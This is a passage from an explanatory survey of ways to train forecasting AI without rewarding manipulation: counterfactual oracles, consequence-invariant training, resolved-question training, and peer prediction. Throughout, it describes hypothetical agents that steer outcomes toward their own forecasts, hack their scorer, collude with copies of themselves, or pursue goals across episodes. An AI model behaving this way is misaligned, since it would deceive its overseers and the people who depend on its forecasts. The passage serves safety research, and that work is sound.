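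If the agent can tamper with the draw, giving read answers a score of zero gives it a reason to change how many cases are erased. Under this score, an erased case always scores at least as high as a read one, so the agent would gain from more erasures. If the company instead used a penalty of (F − o)², the agent would gain from fewer erasures.

### The 26-company experiment

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained an oracle to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the forecast, company i made a profit of 26 − i, so the first company made 25 and the last made nothing. If people did read it, investors and consumers reacted, and the profit became 70 percent of the unread figure plus 60 percent of the forecast. The oracle was a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, and its input identified the company. It learned only from erased episodes, in which nobody read the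 forecast.

Company 20 makes a profit of 6 if nobody reads the forecast, so a fully trained oracle forecasts 6. Once people read that forecast, the profit is 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. Only a forecast of 10.5 would stay accurate after publication, because 10.5 is the only solution to o = 4.2 + 0.6o, where o is the forecast.

During training, the squared error fell to zero in erased episodes but not in read episodes, because the oracle was still forecasting unread profits. By the experiment's formulas, when the oracle forecasts the unread profit perfectly, the read profit is 30 percent higher than the forecast. If all 26 companies come up equally often, the mean squared error in read episodes is then about 19, so a typical forecast misses by a little over 4.

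The experiment confirms that the procedure trains a network to forecast the profits companies earn when nobody reads the forecast. It is weaker evidence about whether the procedure prevents manipulation, since this network couldn't plan and never received feedback on a published forecast. Training the same network on published forecasts would have moved its answer for company 20 toward 10.5, where its error would also have been zero.

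Random erasure also gives the principal a randomized experiment on the effect of publication. Here the average profit of company 20 is 6 in unread episodes and 7.8 in read ones, so publishing the forecast adds 1.8. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, suggests using the oracle itself to detect such an effect. His oracle has no reward function. It predicts the next observation in a sequence, and it assumes an erasure when its input contains a special signal. The principal can compare its predictions with and without the signal, which for company 20 would be 6 and 10.5. But to predict without the signal, the oracle has to know how people react to forecasts, which it would also need to know to manipulate them.

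### The cost in data

At an erasure rate of 1 percent, collecting 1,000 scored cases takes about 100,000 questions. A company that asks one question about each of its 200 daily shipments would need 500 days. Raising the rate to 10 percent cuts this to 50 days. The company gives up 1,000 forecasts either way, but at the higher rate it loses about 20 a day instead of 2.

Armstrong and O'Rourke allow several questions in one episode and add up the scores. If the company groups its shipments in batches of 50, it needs only 20 erasures to get 1,000 scored forecasts. It still has to ask roughly 100,000 questions, and a single storm may delay a whole batch, so the scores contain less information than 1,000 separate ones. The advantage of batching is that related forecasts disappear together, so nobody can work out a hidden one from the others.

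Training on old delivery records would be much cheaper than using erasures. But erasures let the model adjust when the world changes, as Wei Dai (2019) explains in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. In machine learning terms, an erasure means that the developers have selected the current episode for training, so the model keeps learning from live episodes. Christiano adds that if the model can't predict the selection, there can be no noticeable difference between the cases it trains on and the cases people use. He thinks this is more than most applications need, and values it mainly as proof that a robust solution exists with tolerable overhead.

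Christiano's guarantee is about typical behavior. If 1 percent of answers are withheld from readers and scored, any particular harmful answer has a 99 percent chance of reaching a reader, and later scoring cannot undo that.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) limits erasures to the model of the world that the agent uses for planning, so people can read every real answer. The quality of the answers then depends on how well that model describes a world where they are erased, and there are no real erased cases to correct it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) instead gives the predictor no training signal that depends on the consequences of its answers.

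### When the unread world is the wrong one

The most basic objection to counterfactual oracles is that they answer a question the reader didn't ask. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, points out that the answer assumes nobody will read it, so anyone who does read it knows the assumption is false. If the outcome depends on what that person believes, the answer "describes the wrong world".

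Heitzig's example is a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will also see the answer. In his numerical model, the chance is 0.4 if the oracle gives no answer. If it announces 0.4, people's reactions lower the chance to about 0.31. Announcing 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would be self-fulfilling. Heitzig wants the oracle to take readers' reactions into account and report a set of values chosen by a fixed rule, so that it can't pick the future it prefers.

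For warnings, though, it is right to score predictions on what happens when nobody reads them. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* notes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. Suppose a truck has a 0.8 chance of being late, and a dispatcher who reads this will rebook it, which cuts the chance to 0.1. An agent that reports 0.8 and is scored on what happens after the dispatcher reads it averages 0.42, because its warning worked. A counterfactual oracle that gives the same warning averages 0.84, because it is scored only when nobody reads its prediction.

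The principal also has to decide what will happen after an erasure, because that determines what the answers mean. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if doctors test the treatment after an erasure. In a 2019 forum post titled *Contest*, Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle. His own example was choosing which of a million AI safety projects to fund. The funder commits to picking two teams at random after an erasure, funding both for a year and comparing them. It then asks the oracle which team would most consistently win such a comparison. If the funder can score the answer only when the named team is one of the two, it will score an answer in about two of every million erasures. A shorter list would make the question more practical.

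### Repeated questions and other oracles

After an erasure, the company still wants to know whether its shipment will arrive. If it asks a second oracle and reads the answer, the first oracle is no longer predicting what happens when nobody reads a forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking another oracle the same question after an erasure. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, expect people to do it anyway, perhaps by rephrasing the question. Information about a hidden forecast can also leak through the answers to related questions.

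They give the example of OpenAI and DeepMind each asking its own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle ignores the effect of its own forecast but takes account of the other's, and together they can arrive at a fixed point. The numbers for company 20 show how. Suppose two oracles have separate draws with a 1 percent erasure rate, and investors react to whichever forecast they can see. When the first oracle's forecast is hidden, people still read the second's 99 times in 100. If both oracles give the same answer, it has to satisfy

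o = 0.01 × 6 + 0.99 × (4.2 + 0.6o),

which gives about 10.4. The two counterfactual oracles end up almost exactly where an ordinary self-fulfilling forecast would.

A comment on Wei Dai's post traces the problem to the separate random draws. If both oracles used the same draw, their forecasts would be hidden together and each would answer 6, but that requires their owners to cooperate. With separate draws, the owners could score only the cases in which both forecasts were hidden, but those make up one case in 10,000, so collecting 1,000 of them would take about 10 million questions.

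Changing the hypothetical world doesn't easily solve this. Rubi and Johannes consider asking what would happen if the oracle didn't exist, but people in that world would have a reason to build another one. A world in which nobody can build oracles avoids this problem, but it is very different from the real one, and developers can't produce examples of it for training. A commenter suggested imagining that oracles exist but nobody can ever read their predictions. That world would be closer to the real one, but developers would have the same trouble creating training examples.

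The discussion under *Contest* raised a stranger problem with forecasts that overlap in time. One participant proposed asking an oracle to predict the most useful message its users would write to their past selves a week later. If each message included the next oracle's prediction, information could travel back from much more than a week ahead. But if a hostile AI took over in the world where the answers stayed hidden, it could write the message itself. The oracle would predict that message accurately, and people would read it in the ordinary case, where the answers are shown. Wei Dai replied that the hostile AI would have to be willing to accept a loss in its own world to gain control of a different one.

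The participants' remedy was to stop using oracles for N days after an N-day forecast was erased, and to compensate clients from "erasure insurance". The pause would also prevent people from asking the question again. A busy company that requested ten ten-day forecasts a day, with a 1 percent erasure rate, would have an erasure after about ten working days on average. It would then spend roughly half its time without forecasts, which could be expensive. The pause breaks long chains, but a hostile AI that arose within a single forecast's ten days could still send its message back.

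### Emails, log files and the scoring machine

Erasure hides only the forecast. An agent with an email account can still profit by asking the carrier to hurry each truck, because the email works whether or not anyone reads the forecast. A counterfactual oracle blocks influence through the report, but it is safe only if the agent has no other way to act. Armstrong's 2019 post extends the idea to agents that can act, but the extension resembles the path-specific method and needs similar estimates.

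Dai originally argued that a simple, secure scoring machine would rule out manipulation of the reward, since it would only compare a stored number with the recorded outcome. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments that a physical system still computes the score, and that even if it were very hard to hack, the company would be running an AI that was looking for ways to hack it. Dai replied that the risk seemed much smaller than if people looked at the answer before scoring it. Christiano added that gradient descent doesn't train a model to hack its scorer, so the danger would come from whatever goals the model happened to learn.

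Dai came to think the problem was harder than it first seemed. One model might try to make its forecast match the outcome, and another might try to make the machine display a high score. They would behave identically as long as neither could tamper with anything. Even the first might change the outcome to fit its forecast if it escaped its confinement. The company needs a third kind of model, one that tries to be accurate but treats the outcome as beyond its control even when it isn't. Dai called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent" and wasn't sure training could produce it.

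### Agents that care about more than one answer

The proof assumes that the agent cares only about the current question. Suppose the honest answer is 0.5, but an answer of 0.7 would lead a reader to ask next about a shipment with a 0.99 chance of being on time, instead of one with an even chance. The false answer lowers the agent's expected score on the current question by 0.04 if an erasure occurs, or by 0.0004 on average. The easier question raises its expected score on the next one from 0.75 to 0.99 if an erasure occurs, or by about 0.0024 on average. An agent that adds up its rewards over both questions will give the false answer.

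Ending the episode before anyone reads the answer is meant to prevent this. Whether a trained model optimizes only for the current episode depends partly on how developers select the model. A commenter on Dai's post imagined an algorithm that scrambles a model's parameters whenever it fails in an episode and otherwise leaves them unchanged. After a long time, the surviving model would be one whose behavior also helped it succeed in later episodes, even though the algorithm used only the current episode's result. The commenter later agreed that the argument doesn't apply to gradient descent, but thought it still applied to evolutionary methods.

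Christiano replied that most algorithms in common use are known to optimize reward within each episode, at least approximately. Evan Hubinger, also an alignment researcher, thought training could still produce a model with longer-term goals if such models were simpler or easier to find. In the comments on *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, one reader asked why anyone would expect an oracle to care about later questions. A co-author agreed that it probably wouldn't, but said that nothing in training pushes it away from this and developers had no way to test for it.

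Even an agent that cares only about its current score might cooperate with copies of itself. Suppose two agents with the same code each forecast a different truck. Each can word its forecast so that a dispatcher who reads it will also hurry the other agent's truck, raising that truck's chance of arriving on time from 0.5 to 0.9. Neither agent benefits directly from doing this, since it scores zero whenever people read its forecast. But if an agent reasons that its copy will make the same choice, it can expect the favor in return. When its own forecast is hidden, people read the copy's 99 times in 100. Its truck is then on time with probability 0.896, and by reporting that number it gets an average score of about 0.91 instead of 0.75.

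An agent that considers only the causal effects of its own answer has no reason to start such an exchange. It can still be drawn into one if the other agent's favor makes one particular answer come true and that answer also returns the favor. One proposed remedy is to have the agent predict what everyone else would do if it and its copies left their answers blank, then choose its best answer on that assumption. Rubi and Johannes say they don't know how to make training more likely to produce an oracle that ignores both its causal effects and its connections with copies. A shared random draw is easier to arrange when one company runs both agents. It makes the favor worthless, because nobody reads either forecast when the other is scored.

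### Allowing only a few answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a low-bandwidth oracle, which can choose only from a short list of permitted answers. The agent is rewarded for every answer, even though people read them all, so it doesn't have the data problem of a counterfactual oracle. The short list is the safeguard, because an agent that can reply only "yes" or "no" has little opportunity to persuade anyone to release it.

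A short list does not stop a forecast from fulfilling itself. If the warehouse ships on time nine times in ten after a "yes" and late nine times in ten after a "no", the agent will be right 90 percent of the time with either answer. The company should therefore ask only questions for which answering does not change the best answer, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call top answer preserving. It must check that the answer that would earn the most if the agent stayed silent is also the one that would earn the most once people have read and reacted to it.

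For example, the agent might have to name the more profitable of two companies, one expected to earn 10 and the other 6. If being named adds 3 to a company's profit, naming the weaker one raises its profit only to 9, so the stronger one is still the only correct answer. If being named adds 5, naming the weaker one raises its profit to 11, above the stronger one's 10. The agent is then right whichever company it names, and its answer determines which one earns more.

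Some useful questions have no obvious correct answer, even in hindsight. For these, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding both the research project the agent recommends and another chosen at random, then paying the agent according to how much better its choice did. The comparison can be entirely subjective, which makes the method flexible but gives the agent a reason to recommend projects that will impress the judges.

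The agent must also finish one episode before starting another. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider a question with 1,024 possible answers. An answer takes 10 bits to express, but the designers trust messages of only 5 bits, so they could ask two oracles for half the answer each. If the designers can check and reward the first half before asking for the second, the oracles have no reason to work together. If they can judge only the complete answer, both oracles may get more reward by sending two harmless halves of a dangerous message.

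## Training only on a fixed record of past events

With a counterfactual oracle, the company has to wait for new outcomes and go without a forecast each time it scores one. It can avoid both problems by scoring the agent only on shipments whose results were known before the agent produced any output. This reward is outcome-independent, meaning it is computed without observing any event that the agent's output could have affected.

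Suppose the company has records of 10,000 past deliveries. For each one, it shows the agent what the dispatcher knew that morning, hides the result, and scores the forecast with the same quadratic rule as before. The agent can't improve its score by emailing the carrier, because the deliveries have already happened. It can still improve its score by learning, for example by noticing that trucks that left before six were usually on time.

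*AlphaBet* (2026), which trains forecasting agents on resolved questions, includes a theorem that maximizing the reward under a strictly proper score is the same as shrinking the sum of two gaps, one in the agent's information and one in how it reports that information. The sum has no term for changing the event. The company still has to prevent the agent from editing the old scanner logs, since the agent could otherwise make them match its answers.

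### What consequence-invariant training forbids

Developers can still reward influence if they train models on old records but then choose among them by how well each did in use. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues therefore wrote a rule for the whole training process in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The rule is part of the design of Scientist AI, a system under development at LawZero, a nonprofit Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025. The system's core is a Predictor that takes a statement in ordinary language and returns the probability that it is true. Its training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a broad starting assumption and a fixed dataset.

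The rule, Requirement 3.36, covers the training objective, the update rule and the choice among checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. None of these may reward, penalize, rank or select a Predictor because of the consequences of deploying its answers, whether those consequences are real, predicted or only desired. The shipping company would therefore have to give up several common practices:

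- updating the agent on the results of shipments whose forecasts it has published;
- trying ten checkpoints in ten depots and keeping the one with the smallest error;
- training the agent to reduce the errors it expects to make next quarter;
- preferring a version because its forecasts make trucks faster or customers happier.

The last item belongs on the list even though those consequences are good, because a Predictor selected for producing them has still been selected for steering, and its answers may then depend on what they would bring about. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger with a World Cup player for Brazil who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) explains that even anticipated errors must stay out of the objective, because a model trained to reduce them could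 gain by biasing its predictions so that engineers give it more computing power.

The company may still choose between checkpoints by their error on old records held back from training. It may also ask the Predictor what its forecasts will cause.

The paper also gives a mathematical version. Let σ be a relabeling of possible futures that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, and let σQ be the Predictor Q with its queries relabeled in the same way. An objective J is consequence-invariant if J(Q) = J(σQ) for every such σ. A training process is consequence-invariant if an update from σQ to σQ′ is always as likely as one from Q to Q′.

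Consider a marker that starts at 0 on a line and moves one step left or right each turn. Its chance of moving right equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4. Every forecast in that range is accurate once published, so a Predictor could steer the marker to +10 by publishing 0.75 whenever it is below 10 and 0.25 whenever it is above. This symmetry can prevent that. Swapping left and right leaves the prior unchanged, so a Predictor that respects the symmetry and publishes 0.75 at −3 must publish 0.25 at +3, which pushes the marker away from +10.

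The same Predictor could still hold the marker at 0, because pushing inward from both sides is symmetric. The protection depends on how many symmetries a situation has, which the paper does not analyze. Real shipments may have few, since late and on-time trucks differ in many ways besides the label. The rule applies to the training and does not require the finished Predictor to be symmetric. The paper acknowledges that outsiders would find it hard to verify compliance from the model's behavior. Researchers are still studying how the plain-language rule relates to the mathematical one.

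### Asking what a published forecast would cause

A Predictor trained this way can still help a company whose warehouse reacts to forecasts. The company asks for the chance of on-time arrival if it publishes 0.9, if it publishes 0.1, and if it publishes nothing. In the earlier warehouse example, the right answers are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5.

Each question treats the published number as an intervention, a value set from outside. If the Predictor only learned that a forecast of 0.9 had appeared, it might infer that the forecaster had good news about the truck. An intervention gives no such evidence, so it can change the Predictor's estimates of what happens afterwards but not its beliefs about the past. The training process must also block any signal from the predicted consequences back to the Predictor. A separate program, the scaffold, decides what to publish. If several numbers would each prove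 accurate once published, the scaffold chooses among them by explicit rules that people can audit.

The Predictor may get these answers wrong. Records from before its deployment contain no case of warehouse staff reading its forecasts, so it has to work out their reaction from other evidence. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues suggest also training it on toy situations in which predictions affect outcomes. They say that evaluating such questions accurately is an open problem.

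### The bound on dangerous predictors

Removing a reward for steering doesn't guarantee that training never produces a Predictor that steers. *Safety from Honesty* therefore bounds the chance of a dangerous one. The scaffold includes a guardrail, which asks the Predictor how much releasing an answer would raise the risk of some designated harm and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. A Predictor is dangerous if deploying it behind this guardrail would still raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a set threshold, compared with never answering. The bound is

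chance that training yields a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The paper defines the two factors by sorting all possible Predictors into loss bands, which are groups with about the same training error. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the parameters are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. If no band starts with more than one dangerous Predictor in a billion, and training multiplies the share by at most a thousand, the chance that the trained Predictor is dangerous is at most one in a million. This bound holds because the trained Predictor must lie in some band, and the product of the two factors limits the chance of danger in each band. The overall chance is an average over the bands, so it can't exceed that limit.

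The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In the paper's illustration, a chatbot gradually harms 100 users, and the guardrail has to misjudge 100 critical turns with each user. If 1 percent of Predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and the paper offers the figure only to give a sense of scale. But the figure is this small only because it assumes independence. A blind spot for one style of manipulation could cause all 10,000 errors, and the share might then be closer to 1 percent.

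Bengio makes a similar estimate for Go. If one move in a hundred is good enough and a game takes a hundred moves, random play wins with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰. Yet developers have trained programs that win routinely, because each win provided a signal for improving the program. Rarity therefore protects only if training has no comparable signal toward danger. Consequence invariance removes the direct signal, which is the paper's reason to expect a small C_bad. An accidental signal could remain if an ordinary feature that training favors, such as a good fit to the data, happened to correlate with danger.

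The bound thus depends on two quantities that nobody can compute in practice. Testers could refute a claimed R_shell by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but failing to find any would not confirm it. The argument also assumes that nobody rigged the dataset or the prior, and the guarantee is useful only if the guardrail would work when the Predictor's answers exactly matched the posterior. The argument does not cover human misuse, honest mistakes, interactions between several Predictors, or a single self-fulfilling forecast about one truck, which needs no coordinated errors.

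Much of the design exists only as requirements. For example, the paper specifies what contextualization must achieve but does not give a complete algorithm for it. This step rewrites training text so that "the truck left at noon" becomes "the carrier said that the truck left at noon" unless someone measured the departure. LawZero says that its safety case rests on assumptions and falls short of an absolute guarantee. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

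### Forecasters trained on resolved questions

Training on settled outcomes is already common outside LawZero. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model on 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions, using the same quadratic reward as in the shipment example. For each question, the model could run up to three web searches and read pages from before a cutoff date, which was 7 to 90 days before the question resolved. The reward for giving no answer was 0.55, less than the 0.75 the model could always get by answering with a probability of 0.5.

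On 265 later questions, the trained model had an average squared error of 0.254. Claude Opus 4.5, an older and much larger model from Anthropic, had 0.256 with the same tools, at about twenty times the cost. Both did slightly worse than always answering 0.5, which scores 0.25, and the market's prices scored 0.189. Training more clearly improved calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happened. The average mismatch fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and the share of questions the model answered rose from 79 percent to nearly all.

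Two earlier projects gave their models background material in advance instead of letting them search. As Afifi and colleagues recount, Turtel and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 resolved questions and 100,000 synthetic ones. It matched the accuracy of OpenAI's o1 with half the calibration error. Jeen and colleagues (2026) trained a larger open model on about 10,000 questions and scored slightly above Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Their training added 7 points when the model had research to read and 3 when it didn't.

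Developers can also train on past market prices, which are available long before a question resolves. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that models trained on these prices pick up the traders' mistakes.

### When the answers leak

An agent trained on past events cannot change them, but it may still be able to look up how they ended. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) explains why search engines' date filters fail to prevent this. Sites update pages without changing the date, sidebars show current news, and search engines rank old pages with today's algorithms.

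*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) measured how often date-filtered searches return later information, using nearly 400 resolved questions for each of two search engines. With Google's filter on, searches returned at least one page containing major later information for 71 percent of questions, and a page that gave away the answer for 41 percent. For DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81 and 55 percent. A forecaster's average squared error was 0.24 with leak-free pages and 0.10 with pages that had strong leaks. A company that trained its agent on such searches would reward it for finding a page with the answer, but no such page exists yet when the agent has to make a prediction about next week's truck.

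Afifi and colleagues blocked prediction-market sites, filtered pages by date, and had another language model check each remaining result. They also used only questions whose cutoff dates fell after the base model's release, because a model's training text can contain the outcomes of earlier questions. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), models can't reliably identify which of their knowledge dates from before the cutoff, so telling them to ignore what they learned later is not enough.

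Even a faint memory of the outcome inflates a model's score considerably. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) treats a leak as a pull toward the true outcome on the forecast a model would make without it. If the leak moves the forecast a fraction w of the distance, the squared error shrinks to (1 − w)² of its original size. Suppose that without a leak, a model would give a truck a 0.5 chance of arriving on time, and the truck does arrive on time. The squared error would be 0.25. A leak that moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 0.75, cuts the error to 0.0625, a reduction of three quarters.

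Auditors often look for leaked answers by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its training data ends. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), for example, compares scores by date on 3,000 questions drawn from more than 600,000 resolved markets. But scores can also fall over time without a leak, because the training data is more relevant to events near the date it ends. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models using only questions that resolved after their data ended, so none could have memorized an answer. Four of them still did significantly better on the older questions, the pattern that auditors read as a sign of a leak.

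They prove that forecasts and outcomes alone cannot separate leaks from legitimate knowledge, however many questions a tester uses. To tell them apart, a tester can look for a sudden jump in error exactly where the training data ends, since legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, or compare the model with one whose data ended before the test period. Using these methods, they found one sign of leakage among current models, and no significant leak at the tested dates in five models that the simple comparison would have flagged.

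Developers can avoid leaked answers entirely by asking agents about events that haven't happened yet. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains agents this way. They forecast open questions and receive the negative squared error as a reward once the answers arrive, and eight days of this training improved their forecasts. But an agent might influence an outcome that is still open, and Bengio's version of the rule excludes this kind of training. The agents' actions in *FutureWorld* were web searches, which can hardly affect world events. An agent with an email account would again have an incentive to cause the outcomes it predicts.

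### Retraining lets the consequences back in

The record stays fixed only until developers train the next version of the model. *Safety from Honesty* lets them add the observed consequences of deployment to a later dataset as ordinary observations. Each training run then complies with the rule, but its data may include events that earlier forecasts caused.

Company 20 from the 26-company experiment shows how this adds up. It makes a profit of 6 if nobody reads a forecast, and 4.2 plus 0.6 times the forecast if people do. Suppose the first version learns from unread years, and each later version learns only from the most recent profits:

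| Version | Forecast | Profit after publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | 7.80 |
| 2 | 7.80 | 8.88 |
| 3 | 8.88 | 9.53 |
| 4 | 9.53 | 9.92 |

The forecasts climb toward 10.5, the self-fulfilling value. Mixing in all the older records would slow the climb. Training rewarded no version for its effect on profits, and the paper points out that trying to manipulate future data brings no reward in the current run. The loop still changes the company's forecasts, which change what investors do.

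Recording each published forecast next to its outcome lets a later version work out how the forecast affects profit and still predict 6 for a year in which no one reads the forecast. When the published forecast rose from 6 to 7.8, profit rose from 7.8 to 8.88, or 0.6 for each unit of forecast. In real data, other things also change between the two years, so the company would need to withhold some forecasts at random to separate those changes from the effect of publication.

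Choosing which versions to keep is more dangerous than the data, because it can reward influence directly, as in the earlier example of twenty competing models. If one version in a hundred words its forecasts so that dispatchers act on them, and the company keeps the version with the best live score, the share of influential versions rises from 1% to nearly 100%, which corresponds to a C_bad of almost 100.

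Requirement 3.36 forbids selecting versions by their live results when the versions are checkpoints from one training run. Developers make similar choices between runs, for example when they reuse the training recipe of the model that customers liked best. The company would have to apply the rule there too, which is demanding. Withdrawing a version after a bad quarter is also selection by live results, and few companies would keep using a forecaster that had visibly failed.

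### From old records to live shipments

Good behavior on old records is weak evidence of how an agent will behave once it can affect events. This is true even with consequence-invariant training, which gives a model no incentive to start influencing shipments but also doesn't correct a model that would do so if it could.

A model may also be able to tell resolved questions from open ones. Afifi and colleagues published a run in which their trained model was asked whether Donald Trump would hold a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of June 2026. The model wrote that it had to be careful "not to use outcome words" in its search, in case the search turned up later information. It was evidently treating the question as already resolved. The run doesn't show how the model would act on an open question if it had more than a search tool.

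Forecasters like this one also lack other safeguards in the Scientist AI design. They start from language models trained to imitate human writing, including writing by people who pursue goals, whereas the design's Predictor starts from random parameters. They also learn to choose actions that raise their score. During training those actions are searches, but an agent that has learned to do whatever helps its forecast might use an email account for the same purpose.

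An agent trained only on a fixed record becomes less accurate as the world changes. Suppose the carrier opens a new depot and the chance of on-time arrival rises from 0.5 to 0.8. An agent that still reports 0.5 would score 0.75 on the new shipments, while an up-to-date one would average 0.84. The company can narrow this gap without retraining by showing the agent current news when it makes a forecast, which the Scientist AI design permits. If the agent has learned from the record how depots affect delays, news of the opening may be enough for it to correct its forecast.

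Fresh news helps less when the relationships between events change, because the design relies on the assumption that future events follow the same causal mechanisms as past ones. That assumption is reasonable for physics, but less so for a warehouse whose staff have started to plan around the agent's forecasts. To learn how the staff now behave, the agent needs records from after its deployment, which its own forecasts helped to produce.

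## Paying by the judgement of peers or overseers instead of the outcome

Instead of relying on old records, the company can reward live forecasts by paying before the event. It compares the agent's output with someone else's judgement on Wednesday, so nothing that happens to the truck on Friday can change the payment. For a forecaster, the judge is usually another forecaster. For an agent that carries out plans, it is an overseer who approves or rejects each step. (Zero-sum scoring, which pays one forecaster for beating another, also compares forecasters but still uses the outcome.)

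### Peer prediction

Suppose half of all shipments are late, and the company asks several agents whether they have seen a warning sign, such as a road closure. Each agent has a 0.4 chance of having seen one if the shipment will be late and a 0.1 chance if it will be on time. An agent who has seen a sign therefore puts the chance of a late arrival at 0.8, and an agent who hasn't puts it at 0.4.

The company could simply pay two agents for giving the same answer, but that would discourage warnings. An agent that has seen a warning still expects the other agent to have seen nothing with probability 0.66, so it does better by keeping quiet. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, introduced a method called peer prediction that avoids this problem. In the shipment case it works as follows:

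1. An agent says whether it has seen a warning.
2. The company uses this answer to calculate the chance that a second agent will report a warning. The chance is 0.34 after a yes and 0.22 after a no.
3. The company scores that number against the second agent's answer, using the same quadratic rule as before.

If the second agent is honest, an agent with a warning averages 0.776 by reporting it and 0.761 by hiding it. An agent without a warning averages 0.828 by saying so and 0.814 by inventing one. Neither agent gains by lying while the other is honest, so honesty is an equilibrium. Emailing the carrier doesn't raise an agent's pay, because it doesn't change what the second agent has already seen.

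But always answering "no warning" is also an equilibrium. If both agents do this, each earns 0.952, compared with an average of 0.815 for honesty, and neither gains by changing its answer alone. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) lists such equilibria as one of two main limitations of the original method. The other is that whoever runs it must know the agents' shared starting beliefs, here 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1.

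People in laboratory experiments do not always tell the truth under peer prediction, and *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) suggests that the extra equilibria may be part of the reason. The experimenters told participants only the payoffs, whereas a real surveyor would also encourage honesty.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) used peer prediction to score answers from three sizes of Llama 3.1, an open language model. Larger models scored higher on average across 85 subject areas, and scores tended to be higher where the answers were more accurate. Nobody had trained these models with the scores as a reward, so the result doesn't show how a model would behave once it had learned what earns a high score.

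### The Bayesian truth serum

*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) presents a method that removes the need to know the starting beliefs. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than the respondents collectively predicted. The method relies on a pattern described in Marginal Revolution's *Bayesian lie detectors* (2004), which is that people who hold an opinion tend to give higher estimates of how many others share it.

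In the shipment example, agents with a warning expect 34 percent of the others to report one, and agents without a warning expect 22 percent. The score for an answer is the logarithm of its actual share divided by the geometric average of the predicted shares. With many honest respondents, the scores are:

| | Shipment will be late | Shipment will be on time |
|---|---|---|
| Share reporting a warning | 40% | 10% |
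| Average prediction of that share | 26% | 23% |
| Score for "warning" | 0.42 | −0.83 |
| Score for "no warning" | −0.20 | 0.16 |

An agent with a warning puts the probability of a late shipment at 0.8. It expects to score 0.17 if it reports the warning and −0.12 if it joins the majority, so honesty is its best choice even though agents with warnings are a minority in both columns. An agent without a warning expects 0.02 if it reports honestly and −0.33 if it raises a false alarm. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions of the shares.

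Agreeing to report no warnings is also less attractive here. If everyone says "no warning" and predicts that everyone else will, the answer is exactly as common as predicted and scores zero, while honest answers average about 0.06. But respondents could all swap the labels, reporting a warning only when they have seen none. *Equilibrium Selection* proves that, for a large class of mechanisms that don't know the starting beliefs, honesty can never pay strictly more than every such swap.

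The truth serum also needs more respondents than a company with two or three agents can supply. Even a later extension requires many respondents, according to *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016). Prelec's laboratory has applied the method to chess, medical diagnosis and political forecasting, according to MIT's *Bayesian truth serum*.

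### Markets that resolve themselves

In both of these methods, agents answer without seeing one another's answers. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, have them answer in turn, so that a later, better-informed forecast can take the place of the outcome:

1. Each agent sees all the earlier forecasts and then reports its own.
2. After every report, the market ends with a small fixed probability, so no agent knows whether it will be the last.
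3. The last k agents receive a flat fee.
4. Every other agent is paid for how much its report improved on the previous one, measured against the final forecast.

Let r be the final forecast of on-time arrival, q the agent's report and q′ the report before it. The payment is

r log(q/q′) + (1 − r) log((1 − q)/(1 − q′)).

Suppose the forecast stands at 0.5 and an agent with a warning lowers it to 0.2. The agent earns 0.33 if the market ends at 0.1 and loses 0.36 if it ends at 0.6. When everyone else is honest, an honest agent expects the final forecast to equal its own on average, because it can't predict which way later information will move the forecast. An agent that repeats the previous forecast earns zero, so agents can't profit by agreeing on an uninformative number.

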